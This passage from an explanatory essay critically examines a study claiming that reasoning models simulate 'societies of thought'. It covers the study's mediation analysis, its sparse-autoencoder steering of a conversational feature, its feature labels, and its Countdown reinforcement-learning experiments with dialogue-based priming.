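The value in the table fits "more than 20%". The value in the text is close to the "over 60%" in Kim and colleagues' abstract on Google's research website, so it is probably left over from the same earlier draft. The total of 0.26 matches neither sum.

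If 0.253 is right, about three-quarters of the advantage lies in the direct path, which none of the counted behaviours explain. In the abstract, however, Kim and colleagues describe the conversational behaviours and roles as "together accounting for the accuracy advantage", which sounds like all of it. Their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference keeps the same wording and has no percentage or corrected figures. Anyone who wants to cite a share should first check the latest full text for a corrected table.

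The percentage is a share of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage at equal trace length, not of the advantage someone would see by simply comparing the models' scores. Length has a coefficient of −0.134 in the accuracy equation, so longer traces are less often correct, other things being equal. If reasoning models' traces are four times as long as ordinary ones, this lowers their predicted accuracy by about 0.19. The study controls for length but doesn't count it as a path, so its total advantage leaves out this reduction and could be roughly twice the difference in the models' scores.

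### Why the paths can't establish cause

This is a mediation analysis. Interpreting a path as cause and effect requires assuming that nothing unmeasured influences both the behaviour and the accuracy, and that the behaviour leads to the correct answer rather than the other way round. The judge counted the behaviours in finished traces, so the data cannot test either assumption.

Positive roles are the clearest example, because a model would naturally write something approving *after* it finds the right answer. In one printed trace, a small model spends a long time on an arithmetic puzzle and writes "Yes, that's it!" only after reaching the target of 75, so the approval didn't help it find the answer.

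An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose an ordinary model solves 50 of 100 problems and never writes "that works", while a reasoning model solves 80 and writes the phrase in exactly those 80 traces. In the reasoning model's traces, the phrase predicts success perfectly, so its coefficient is 1. The phrase appears in 80% of those traces, so the indirect effect through it is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The reasoning model's actual advantage is only 0.3, so the direct effect must be −0.5. By this analysis, the phrase accounts for more than twice the reasoning model's whole advantage, even though deleting it from every trace would leave all the answers unchanged.

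The "societies of thought" study also assumes that social behaviours lead to cognitive ones. But the judge often applies both kinds of label to the same words, as it did when DeepSeek-R1 rejected "cast" in favour of "hurled". The conflict can hardly have caused the backtracking if both labels refer to the same two sentences. An analyst could assume the reverse, that checking one's work produces conversational language, and the data could not show which version is right.

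Better observational data could rule out some of these explanations. Each model answered each problem only once, so the study could not compare one model's successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Collecting twenty attempts per problem would allow that comparison, and differences between models would no longer matter. Counting only the behaviours that occur before the final answer first appears in the trace would exclude approval written afterwards. Even then, an attempt that starts well might contain both more agreement and a correct answer, so the evidence would be weaker than that from an experiment that changes the behaviour itself.

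## Looking for voices in a model's internal activity

To test whether conversation helps a model reason, Kim and colleagues changed a model's internal activity while it was writing, then measured its traces and accuracy. They also searched that activity for signs of varied personalities and expertise.

These experiments all used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, not DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B. DeepSeek made this small model by distillation, training an existing Llama model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. It has about one-eightieth as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1 and could produce similar text through a different internal process. The small model is far cheaper to run, but researchers can also examine the large one directly. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes tools the company trained on the full DeepSeek-R1.

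### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it has a long list of numbers for every token. In DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Single numbers are hard to interpret, because the model spreads each pattern over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large fixed stock:

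$$h \approx \hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $h$ is the original list for one token and $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$, which is also a list of 4,096 numbers, and $z_i$ is how active the feature is on that token. The constant $b$ is the same for every token. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), which applies the method to reasoning habits, gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

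$$\lVert \hat{h}-h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt list. The second penalizes the number of active features, so nearly all features are inactive on any one token. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Training doesn't give the features names. To interpret a feature, a person or another language model looks at passages where the feature is active and guesses what they have in common.

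The autoencoder in the study comes from OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill*, a public collection with three versions. Two were trained partly or wholly on mathematical reasoning text. Kim and colleagues used the third, which was trained only on SlimPajama, a general text collection. SlimPajama is a sensible source for finding conversation, but features learned from it may be a poor guide to what happens in an arithmetic trace.

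### How the authors chose feature 30939

The autoencoder reads layer 15, about halfway through the model, and has 32,768 features. The authors collected about 50 text samples in which each feature was active. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a smaller model from the same family as the main judge, scored each sample from 0 ("clearly a single-person thought") to 100 ("clearly a conversation or a response to someone"). A feature's conversation ratio is the share of its samples that counted as conversational. A feature became a candidate if its ratio was above 50% and at least half of its activity fell within the first four tokens of a sentence.

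Kim and colleagues chose feature 30939 from the candidates by hand. It is active on words such as "Oh!", and Gemini-2.5-Pro summarized it as "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". They chose it because research on human conversation links expressions of surprise to shifts between contrasting perspectives. It is active on only 0.016% of tokens, or about one in 6,000.

The feature's conversation ratio is 65.7%, so about a third of the samples were not conversational. With 50 samples, the 95% interval runs from roughly 52% to 79%. The ratio puts the feature in the 99th percentile, but around 300 features score at least as high. The preprint doesn't report how many candidates passed both filters, or whether the authors steered any others. If this feature was the best of twenty they tried, the result would be weaker evidence than if it was the only one.

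### The steering experiment

The test was Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle also used in the study's training experiment. The model must combine the given numbers to reach a target, using each number only once. For the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

While the model worked on 1,024 such puzzles, Kim and colleagues added the feature's direction to its layer-15 activity at every token:

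$$h'_t = h_t + s \cdot d_{30939}$$

$h_t$ is the normal activity at token $t$, and $s$ is the steering strength. A positive $s$ pushes the activity towards the feature's direction, and a negative $s$ pushes it away. The study tested strengths from −15 to +15 but dropped the two extremes because accuracy fell. The push applies to every token, but the feature is normally active on only one in thousands, so even moderate steering puts the model in a state that ordinary text would almost never produce.

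Accuracy was 27.1% without steering, 54.8% at +10 and 23.8% at −10. The table shows how each measure changed from its unsteered level. The behaviours are in extra or missing instances per trace:

| Measure | Change at −10 | Change at +10 | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in percentage points | −3.3 | +27.7 | No |
| Question-answering | −0.83 | +2.20 | Yes |
| Perspective shift | −0.97 | +1.16 | Yes |
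| Conflict of perspectives | −1.35 | +1.06 | Yes |
| Reconciliation | −0.05 | +0.42 | Yes |
| Verification | −2.30 | +5.82 | No |
| Backtracking | −1.14 | +0.88 | No |
| Subgoal setting | −0.17 | +0.62 | No |
| Backward chaining | −0.35 | +0.81 | No |

The gain at +10 is far too large to be chance. Because the authors added the direction to the model's activity, they can also conclude that it caused the gain, which the comparison between models couldn't establish. The fall at −10 is less certain. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about half a point, although a paired analysis of the same puzzles could narrow it.

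The results at −10 fit poorly with the idea that conflict between perspectives drives accuracy. Negative steering removed more conflict than positive steering added, yet it lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while positive steering raised it by almost 28. Perhaps the puzzles the model solves without steering are easy enough that it doesn't need to reconsider its reasoning. Even so, conflict and accuracy clearly don't rise and fall together in any simple way.

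### More voices or a longer search?

Kim and colleagues print one trace at each strength, for a puzzle with the target 75. The unsteered trace is a single paragraph of about 120 words. In it, the model multiplies and divides by numbers that aren't in the puzzle, then gives a wrong answer without checking it. The trace at +10 is nearly 700 words long, even with its middle section cut out. There, the model tries one combination after another until it reaches (46 + 54) + (52 − 77), then checks the result.

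This kind of persistence helps in Countdown because a model can recognize a correct answer as soon as it finds one. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, six attempts would solve about 26% of puzzles and sixteen would solve about 56%, without any change in the quality of the attempts. More attempts would also explain why verification rose most, since each failed attempt can end in a remark such as "those are still not 75".

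The study did not adjust its main accuracy result for length. A path model fitted to the steering data gives an indirect effect of 0.066 through the cognitive behaviours and a direct effect of 0.228. The study interprets the direct effect as "more effective exploration of the solution space", but it is whatever the counted behaviours don't explain, which could include the benefit of writing more.

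Steering itself probably lengthens the traces, so controlling their length directly would be a better test than adjusting for it statistically. One could let the unsteered model keep trying until it has written as much as the steered model, then compare their accuracy.

The printed traces suggest a more specific explanation, that steering switches the model into its usual way of thinking. The trace at +10 begins "Okay, so I have this problem where". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace that the same small model wrote about an ant on a cube without steering, and it begins with the same words. That trace also has the "Hmm", "Let me try" and "Alternatively" of the steered Countdown trace. The unsteered Countdown trace is different from both and reads like the tidy reports that ordinary models write.

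If this is typical, the 27.1% may be the accuracy of a reasoning model that often isn't reasoning in its normal way, perhaps because of how the prompt asked for the work. Steering would then restore an ability the model already had. A few printed traces aren't enough to establish this, but researchers could easily test it by beginning each unsteered trace with "Okay, so I have this problem" and letting the model continue. If accuracy rose to about 55%, the gain wouldn't depend on a conversational feature.

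The steered trace doesn't settle the matter either. In the printed part, "wait" occurs nine times and "Oh" only once, so steering an "Oh!" feature mostly produced a different word. The trace uses "I" throughout and reads like one person thinking aloud. The authors counted conversational behaviours in the steered traces but don't report running the prompt that counts voices, which would have been the most direct test of whether steering adds any.

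Signs of self-questioning can also increase without any improvement in the reasoning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed the most active features of a similar distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in thinking mode. The model then wrote longer text with more comments on its own reasoning, but the text was less informative. In the Countdown experiment, by contrast, accuracy rose, so the extra text was evidently useful. Still, an increase in such language is weak evidence of a livelier debate, because damaging the model's activity can have a similar effect.

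### Steering other features

To test whether steering almost any feature would have helped, Kim and colleagues drew 300 conversational and 300 non-conversational features at random. They steered each feature on 16 puzzles, at twice the highest activity they had seen for it in the text samples. Feature 30939 produced much larger gains than either group. On average, the conversational features raised accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points more than the non-conversational ones, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.8.

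The comparison with random features was necessary because Ward and colleagues found that adding random noise to the small model's activity also made it write "Wait" more often, while the text stayed coherent. The comparison makes it unlikely that the gain from feature 30939 came only from disturbing the model's activity.

This comparison is weaker evidence that the benefit comes from conversation. The random conversational features had to have an above-average conversation ratio, though not necessarily one above 50%, and be active near the start of sentences. The non-conversational features had to have a below-average ratio, with no stated condition about position. The difference in position matters because a feature that affects how sentences begin could lead the model to start more of them with "So", "But" or "Let's try", whether or not it has anything to do with conversation. A fairer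 comparison would draw both groups from features active near the start of sentences.

Conversational features have an average advantage of about 4 points, while feature 30939 gained nearly 28. If conversation in general were responsible for that gain, conversational features should usually help a lot, so most of the gain must come from something the typical conversational feature lacks. The results for single features are too noisy to show what that is. Each feature was tested on only 16 puzzles, so one with no effect could easily score 20 points above or below the true rate by chance.

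### What a feature's name can establish

The experiment's interpretation depends on feature 30939 representing conversational surprise, not just a few words that often occur with it. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues searched the same small model for features tied to words that reasoning models use often, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". AIRI, the Moscow institute where several of them work, describes these words as signs of uncertainty and self-reflection. Much the same vocabulary is therefore consistent with one uncertain thinker as well as with several speakers.

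*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features respond to reasoning or only to its typical wording. In each of 22 set-ups, the researchers selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the figures were 77% and 59% on two collections of reasoning text.

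For features that passed this test, a language model wrote counterexamples, which were either passages without reasoning that might activate the feature or paraphrases of reasoning that might leave it inactive. None of the 248 features that the researchers examined this way met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. The definition is strict, and Ma and colleagues allow that reasoning may be spread over many features or mixed with verbal cues in a single one.

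They studied different features from Kim and colleagues, who selected for conversation instead of reasoning, but the same test would be easy to apply to Kim and colleagues' features. One could insert "Oh!" into a recipe or a legal notice to see whether feature 30939 becomes active, and remove "Oh!" from surprised replies to see whether it stays active. If the feature followed the word in both cases, the label "conversational surprise" would overstate what it detects.

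An accuracy gain can't confirm that a feature is named correctly either. Ma and colleagues point out that earlier researchers substantially raised benchmark scores with simple changes to a model's wording, so a feature that only prompts certain words could raise accuracy too. In their small steering test on a different model, Gemma-3-12B, three features left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6% on graduate-level science questions.

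Ward and colleagues found a direction that causes backtracking but is not a reliable sign of it. They calculated it by subtracting the small model's overall average activity from its average activity shortly before it backtracked. Adding the direction made the model backtrack more. But in normal traces the direction was present almost everywhere, including where no backtracking followed, and some backtracking happened without it. They also found the direction in the original Llama model, where adding it did not cause backtracking. So even when steering reliably produces a behaviour, the direction may represent something more general that triggers the behaviour in the trained model.

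### Counting personality and expertise features

Kim and colleagues also tested whether steering made the model's internal activity more diverse. They took a short description of each feature from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features. GPT-4o-mini had written these descriptions based on text that strongly activated each feature. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite then scored each description from 0 to 100 for its relevance to personality and to expertise. Using a cut-off of 50, they classified 5,455 of the 32,768 features as personality-related and 15,436 as expertise-related.

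For each trace, the researchers calculated two measures within each group of features. Coverage is the number of features active at least once, and entropy measures how evenly the activity is spread over them. If two features are active on eight tokens each, entropy is higher than if one is active on fifteen tokens and the other on one, although coverage is 2 in both cases.

Both measures rose at +10, after adjustment for length and for differences between puzzles:

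| Group | Extra features active | Increase in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Personality-related | 316 | 0.262 |
| Expertise-related | 391 | 0.096 |

The printed formula for entropy can't have produced these figures. It is

$$H_c = -\sum_{f \in c} a_f \log a_f$$

where $a_f$ is the number of tokens on which feature $f$ is active. Entropy requires each feature's share of the total activity, not the raw number. With natural logarithms, the formula gives about −33 for the pair of features with eight tokens each, and the result becomes more negative as a trace gets longer. Replacing each count with its share gives 0.69 for the even pair and 0.23 for the uneven one, as it should. The published increases are a plausible size for a calculation with shares, so this is probably a mistake in the formula and not in the analysis. On that reading, an increase of 0.262 is equivalent to having about 30% more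 features in equal use.

Length is a bigger problem. Longer texts activate more features for the same reason that they contain more distinct words. The adjustment again assumes that each quadrupling of length adds the same number of features. Suppose the number of active features were ten times the square root of the word count. A trace of 100 words would activate 100 features, one of 400 words 200, and one of 1,600 words 400. The second quadrupling adds twice as many features as the first, so even after the adjustment, part of the effect of length could look like an effect of steering.

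The paper also doesn't report what happened to the features in neither group. If those increased just as much, steering would have made the activity more varied in general, with no special connection to personality or expertise.

### What the labels include

Nearly half of all the features count as expertise-related, because the prompt's definition includes "specialized terminology and concepts" from any field. The study lists 16 expertise features that became more active under steering, and 13 of them concern mathematics, such as "numeric values and their mathematical operations". A longer attempt at an arithmetic puzzle naturally contains more arithmetic, so this increase doesn't suggest that experts from different fields are contributing.

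Two of the other three descriptions are about alternative medicine and automotive engineering. Their features already have activity ratios of 0.299 and 0.269 before steering, among the higher values in the list, though the table doesn't define the ratio. Countdown traces are unlikely to discuss alternative medicine often, so these features probably respond to something else in the traces, and their descriptions, which come from general text, probably don't apply.

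The personality group has similar problems. A feature for "words and phrases related to gambling or casino contexts" scored 75 for personality, higher than one for "phrases indicating emotional or subjective experiences", which scored 70. This may be because the prompt lists risk-taking as a personality trait. Many other descriptions in the group concern subjects a text might mention, such as literature or social justice. A single author can mention many subjects and feelings, so a range of them in a text does not have to mean several voices.

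Two features appear in both lists with different descriptions:

| Feature | Description in the personality list | Description in the expertise list |
|---|---|---|
| 26139 | Social interaction and community engagement | Integers and their properties |
| 14476 | Emotional or sensational themes in narratives | Quantities and their units |

Each feature has the same activity ratios in both lists. For feature 26139, the ratio rises from 0.059 to 0.143, and the authors count this one increase as evidence of both more varied personality and more varied expertise. The mathematical descriptions are much more believable for an arithmetic puzzle. Neuronpedia may have had two descriptions for each of these features, or someone may have matched descriptions to the wrong feature numbers. If the feature numbers are wrong, the error could affect many more than two features, and checking the full list against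 Neuronpedia would show how many.

Even accurate labels wouldn't show that the features correspond to voices. Coverage and entropy describe a whole trace, so they can't distinguish one voice with a broad vocabulary from several voices with different characters. A better test would use the turns the judge assigns to each voice. If the "Critical Verifier" and the "Associative Expert" in the chemistry trace were distinct inside a model, each should activate its own set of features in each of its turns, even with cue words such as "but" removed.

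### Reading other models' traces with the same kind of tool

As a cross-check, Kim and colleagues gave finished traces from four models to Llama-3.1-8B-IT and recorded its activity with a sparse autoencoder at layer 16. One of the four was Llama-3.1-8B-IT itself, and the others were the larger Llama model, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek-R1 traces activated more personality and expertise features and had higher entropy. They interpret this as agreement between the internal activity and the judge's reading of the text.

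The internal activity was measured in Llama-3.1-8B-IT as it read the traces, not in the models that wrote them. It therefore doesn't show how those models work, just as Llama's response to a novel with many characters wouldn't show how the novelist's brain works. The cross-check is best understood as a second reading of the same text by a different model. It provides some check on Gemini-2.5-Pro, which played no part in measuring the activity, although a smaller Gemini model sorted the features.

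The published comparison shows each model's distribution of coverage and entropy, with no mention of an adjustment for trace length. DeepSeek-R1's longer traces would activate more features even if they were no more varied from one sentence to the next. Cutting each trace to the length of DeepSeek-V3's trace for the same problem would remove most of this advantage. The cross-check also leaves out QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B-IT, although the gap between them was larger than the gap between the DeepSeek pair on nearly all of the judge's diversity measures.

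## Tracking the behaviours as a model is trained

In the steering experiment, Kim and colleagues chose which way to steer a finished model. They also trained a small model to solve puzzles, to see which habits it would develop when only its answers mattered, and ran their counting prompt on its traces as it improved.

The model, Qwen-2.5-3B, is a base model with 3 billion parameters. It practised Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the steering experiment, for 250 training steps. At each step it made four attempts at every puzzle in a batch, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model according to their scores. The score for an attempt was

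$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{format}$$

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 if the attempt has a marked block of reasoning and a single marked answer written as an equation. A correct answer in the right format earns a total reward of 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, whether or not the reasoning sounds like a conversation.

Every ten steps, the model solved 1,024 puzzles that it had not trained on, and the judge counted the behaviours in each trace. The design closely follows *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), which used the same puzzle, algorithm and number of steps but looked only for the four cognitive behaviours.

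### How the counts changed

Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Gandhi and colleagues had reached about 60% with the same model, so this part of the result looks reliable.

Question-answering rose first and fastest, followed by perspective shifts and conflicts. Perspective shifts peaked around step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation stayed low throughout. Verification rose alongside question-answering, and backtracking followed conflict.

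Kim and colleagues call the increase in conversational behaviours spontaneous, which is fair in that nobody rewarded it. But training may have strengthened existing behaviours instead of creating new ones. Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-3B already verified and backtracked before any reinforcement learning, far more than the similar-sized Llama-3.2-3B did. They point out that this kind of training can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts.

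Longer responses could also explain some of the increase. In the earlier experiment, Qwen's responses became much longer around step 30, just as its accuracy improved. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they compared models and steering strengths, but they don't mention doing so for the training curves.

The "societies of thought" study interprets the later fall in shifts as the model finding answers with fewer changes of approach. Gandhi and colleagues noticed that, late in training, their model stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one solution after another. A judge that looks for announced changes of approach would then find fewer of them, even if the model was trying just as many ideas. A program could check whether it was by counting the different calculations in each trace, without a judge.

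The timing is approximate because the published curves are running averages in which each new point has a weight of one-fifth. If the points are ten training steps apart, such a curve lags a steady rise by about 40 steps. The order of the behaviours should still hold, because all the curves are smoothed in the same way, but the real peak in shifts may have come well before step 160.

### One voice at step 40

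Kim and colleagues print two traces from the training. At step 40, the model had to make 29 from 53, 12, 64 and 28. It listed ten expressions, such as "53 - 12 + 7", most of which contain numbers that aren't in the puzzle. It didn't calculate any of them and settled on 53 − 12 − 3, which is 38. A correct answer is 53 + 12 + 28 − 64.

The judge found one voice, a "methodical problem-solver", and none of the four cognitive behaviours. It also counted one instance of question-answering, although the trace contains no question.

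### Two voices at step 120

By step 120 the model was working out its calculations and comparing the results with the target. Asked to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44, it tried eight calculations, with comments in between. The judge assigned the calculations to a "diligent calculator and executor" and the comments to an "evaluator". The evaluator's first remark is "None of these combinations seem to solve the problem."

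Each voice has five turns, with these totals:

| Label | Calculator | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective shift | 7 | 2 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 8 | 0 |
| Reconciliation | 0 | 0 |
| Verification | 8 | 0 |
| Backtracking | 2 | 2 |
| Disagrees | 3 | 0 |
| Shows tension | 0 | 3 |

Question-answering, conflict and verification were each counted eight times, once for each failed sum. On the fifth sum, for example, the model wrote "Let's try another approach", added up some numbers and concluded, "This equals 164, not 14." From that short turn, the judge recorded a question with its answer, a perspective shift, a conflict of perspectives, a verification and an act of backtracking. Under the prompt for Bales's roles, it also recorded a disagreement.

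Each label is defensible under its own definition, since even "not 14" corrects the suggestion that the sum might work. But the labels overlap, as they did in DeepSeek-R1's rewriting task. If most traces look like this one, verification and question-answering rise together during training because the judge counts the same sentences under both labels.

The new approach was not new either. The eight sums contain only four different calculations:

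| Calculation | Result | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 66 − 56 + 44 − 3 | 51 | 1 |
| 56 − 66 + 3 + 44 | 37 | 2, 4 and 6 |
| 56 + 66 + 44 − 3 | 163 | 3, 5 and 7 |
| 56 − 66 + 44 − 3 | 31 | 8 |

The model introduced one sum as "another approach", but it was the third sum with its numbers in a different order (and an arithmetic slip, since the result is 163). It introduced the seventh sum as "another combination", but that was the same calculation again. The judge counted a perspective shift both times, so in this trace, at least, the count reflects how often the model announced a change, whether or not it made one.

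### Two speakers, or trial and error with comments?

Kim and colleagues describe the two voices as simulated personas that recognize "their collectivity" by using the pronoun "we". There is some basis for separating the voices, because the text alternates between calculating and taking stock, and nothing in the step-40 trace resembles taking stock.

The case for two speakers is weaker. All eight conflicts and all three disagreements occur in the calculator's own turns, when a sum fails to reach the target. The evaluator never objects to or proposes a particular sum. When the evaluator suggests rethinking the approach, the calculator next repeats a sum it has already tried. "We" is also the normal pronoun in written mathematics, and the evaluator switches from "I" to "we" within a single turn.

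A second thinker with a different point of view could have helped here. All eight sums use only addition and subtraction. Because 3 is the only odd number in the puzzle, adding and subtracting all four numbers always gives an odd result, so it can't give 14. The solution, 44 − 3 × (66 − 56), needs multiplication. The evaluator instead concluded that the puzzle "might be impossible", and the trace ends without an answer.

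The personality descriptions don't match the printed scores, so they don't settle the question. The main text describes an exploratory thinker high in openness and extraversion, and reflection "marked by Neuroticism". But in the table for step 120, the two voices score only 1.5 and 2 out of 5 for extraversion, and both score 2 for neuroticism. A figure caption describes the single voice at step 40 as "moderately high" in openness, but its score is 1.5.

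Kim and colleagues report voices for these two traces only. Running the voice prompt on all the traces from every checkpoint would show whether a second voice usually appears during training, and whether it appears before or after accuracy starts to rise.

### Training on dialogues first

Conversational behaviour and accuracy could rise together without one causing the other, so Kim and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. They had a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-IT, write 3,600 dialogues in which two, three or four characters solve a problem. They selected 600 dialogues with correct answers, 200 for each group size. They used 500 of these for training and 100 for validation. The larger model also wrote correct single-voice solutions to the same 600 problems.

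One copy of the small model learned to imitate the dialogues, and another learned to imitate the single-voice solutions. Both then went through reinforcement learning on Countdown, as did a copy with no such preparation. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B. The accuracies below come from the preprint, except the 6%, which comes from *A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper*:

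| Model and training step | No preparation | Single-voice examples | Dialogue examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 6% | 28% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | not stated | 5% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | not stated | 18% | 40% |

Most of Qwen's gain at step 40 came from training on worked solutions of either kind. Single-voice solutions raised accuracy by 22 percentage points, and dialogues raised it by 32.

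The preprint is inconsistent about what happened later. According to the main text, the dialogue-trained models "reach higher asymptotic accuracy", meaning a higher level once improvement stops, but according to a figure caption, both conditions "eventually converge". According to the essay, the published chart shows that the two Qwen versions ended at almost the same accuracy, but the two Llama versions did not. Dialogue examples therefore gave Qwen an early lead and Llama a lasting one, at least within 250 steps. The Decoder reported that Qwen's single-voice version "stalled" at 28%, but the model was still improving when it reached that figure.

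A 10-point gap at step 40 is larger than the choice of test puzzles would explain, since the margin of error on the difference is about four points with 1,024 puzzles. But chance also affects training, and accuracy is rising steeply at this stage, so much of the gap could arise if one run happened to start improving a few steps earlier. The preprint doesn't mention repeated runs with different random starting points. The Llama gap at step 150 is more than twice as large and harder to attribute to chance.

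### What the single-voice comparison rules out

Both versions were trained on the same problems, with correct answers from the same larger model, so having more problems or more correct answers to learn from can't explain why the dialogue version did better. Kim and colleagues conclude that "conversational structure itself" drives the improvement, but the two sets of examples also differ in other ways.

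For the single-voice solutions, the larger model was told only to reason step by step between tags. For the dialogues, it was also told not to be too polite and that disagreement can help the reasoning. In the dialogue for a printed number-theory problem, one character wrongly rejects the factors 2 and 7, and the other corrects the mistake. The single-voice solution goes straight to the answer. The dialogue therefore gives a model trained on it an example of noticing and correcting an error, which would be useful in Countdown even if a single voice did both.

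The dialogues and single-voice solutions also differ in length. In one printed problem, about assigning outfits to models, the dialogue is about twice as long as the single-voice solution, even without its character descriptions. A small language model that learns to write more could make more attempts at each puzzle.

In the Llama experiment, the researchers joined the characters' remarks into a single block of reasoning to make the lengths comparable. This only partly addresses the problem, because removing the tags shortens the examples a little but the dialogues could still contain more reasoning. The change does show that separate tagged turns aren't necessary for the benefit. The resulting text was continuous and kept phrases such as "Wait a second" and "You're right", which is closer to how reasoning models write.

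Gandhi and colleagues ran two controls that the dialogue experiment lacks. In one, they prepared Llama with examples as long as their real ones but filled with placeholder text. Llama ended at about 30–35%, no better than without preparation, so extra length alone did not help. In the other, they used examples with the right reasoning habits but wrong answers, and Llama did as well as with correct ones. Llama also improved substantially with examples containing only backtracking. None of these examples needed to be a conversation between characters, so self-correction is a serious rival explanation for the benefit of dialogue.

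Their results also raise the possibility that tidy single-voice examples held Llama back. Llama reached about 30% in their experiment with no preparation, while Kim and colleagues' single-voice version levelled off at 18%. But the set-ups differ, and a caption in the newer study describes the unprepared model as the slowest learner.

The most direct test would be to rewrite each dialogue as one person's thoughts, keeping every step, mistake and correction but removing the characters. If the rewritten examples worked equally well, the benefit would come from the reasoning and not from having several speakers.

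It is also unclear what the small models were trained on. Kim and colleagues describe the dialogues in their methods as solutions to Countdown puzzles, but the three printed pairs concern number theory, combinatorics and people swapping coloured balls. In their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, they claim faster improvement only over base models and omit the comparison with single-voice examples. They may have left it out to shorten the text, but only that comparison bears on dialogue specifically.

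### From arithmetic to political claims

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to a different task. They prepared models with Countdown dialogues, this time written by GPT-4.1, and then used reinforcement learning to train them on 23,299 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models had to classify each claim as true, half true or false.

The prepared models improved faster at first than unprepared models. But this test had no single-voice version, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from dialogue and how much from seeing worked solutions of any kind. On Countdown, seeing worked solutions of any kind accounted for most of Qwen's early gain.

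### Related work in 2026

Nobody appears to have directly repeated the training experiment in published work. The closest evidence comes from *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), where people rather than an automatic judge counted the candidate answers and changes of idea in traces from models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Both counts tended to be higher where accuracy was higher. This supports a link between exploring alternatives and answering correctly, but it is a correlation across models and benchmarks, and a single voice could produce high counts of both.

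*One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a single model plays every participant in a group conversation and is rewarded at the end. Empathy, persuasion and compromise emerged without separate rewards. The researchers set up the conversation and the goals were social, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would invent a conversation to solve an arithmetic puzzle. *Position* (2026) proposes that a model could learn by talking to itself in several synthetic voices, often with opposing roles, but it argues for this approach without testing it.

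## Reading the same traces as one reasoner's steps

A reasoning trace can also be read more simply, as one reasoner trying an idea, finding something wrong with it and trying another. On this reading, "wait" and "but" mark the points where the reasoner checks its work or changes course, so a second speaker isn't needed to explain them. Researchers were labelling traces this way before the "societies of thought" study appeared.

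### Labelling steps instead of speakers

Gandhi and colleagues, whose prompt the study borrowed, define their four cognitive behaviours by how a passage affects the solution. They chose these four because they depart from linear reasoning and are easy to recognize in text. GPT-4o-mini counted the behaviours by answering a separate question about each one for every trace, which did not require identifying who was speaking.

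Their best evidence that such habits help without any dialogue comes from an experiment on what a model reads before reinforcement learning. They had Qwen-2.5-32B select two sets of mathematical web pages, one that contained the four behaviours and a control set that mostly lacked them. The same model rewrote both sets as questions, first-person thoughts and answers. After further training on 8.3 million tokens of the behaviour-rich text, Llama-3.2-3B improved at Countdown about as much as Qwen-2.5-3B did. The Llama model trained on the control text improved little. The experiment did not test a dialogue version, which might have worked better still.

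Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used a finer scheme. After reading 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, they settled on six labels:

- initialization, or restating the task
- deduction
- adding knowledge
- example testing, or trying a case to see whether an idea holds
- uncertainty estimation
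- backtracking

GPT-4o then split each response into parts and gave each part one label. On 100 tasks, five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models averaged 27.6 sentences per response and five comparison models averaged 14.4. The distilled models also spent a larger share of their sentences on backtracking, uncertainty and example testing. A longer response doesn't automatically raise these shares. Kim and colleagues found much the same contrast but described it in terms of speakers.

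For four of the behaviours, the researchers also looked for a corresponding direction in the models' internal activity. Adding the backtracking direction made three distilled models backtrack more on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. One of the three was DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the model that Kim and colleagues steered. The evaluation measured how much text received each label, so it shows that the researchers could control the behaviour, but not whether doing so improved the answers.

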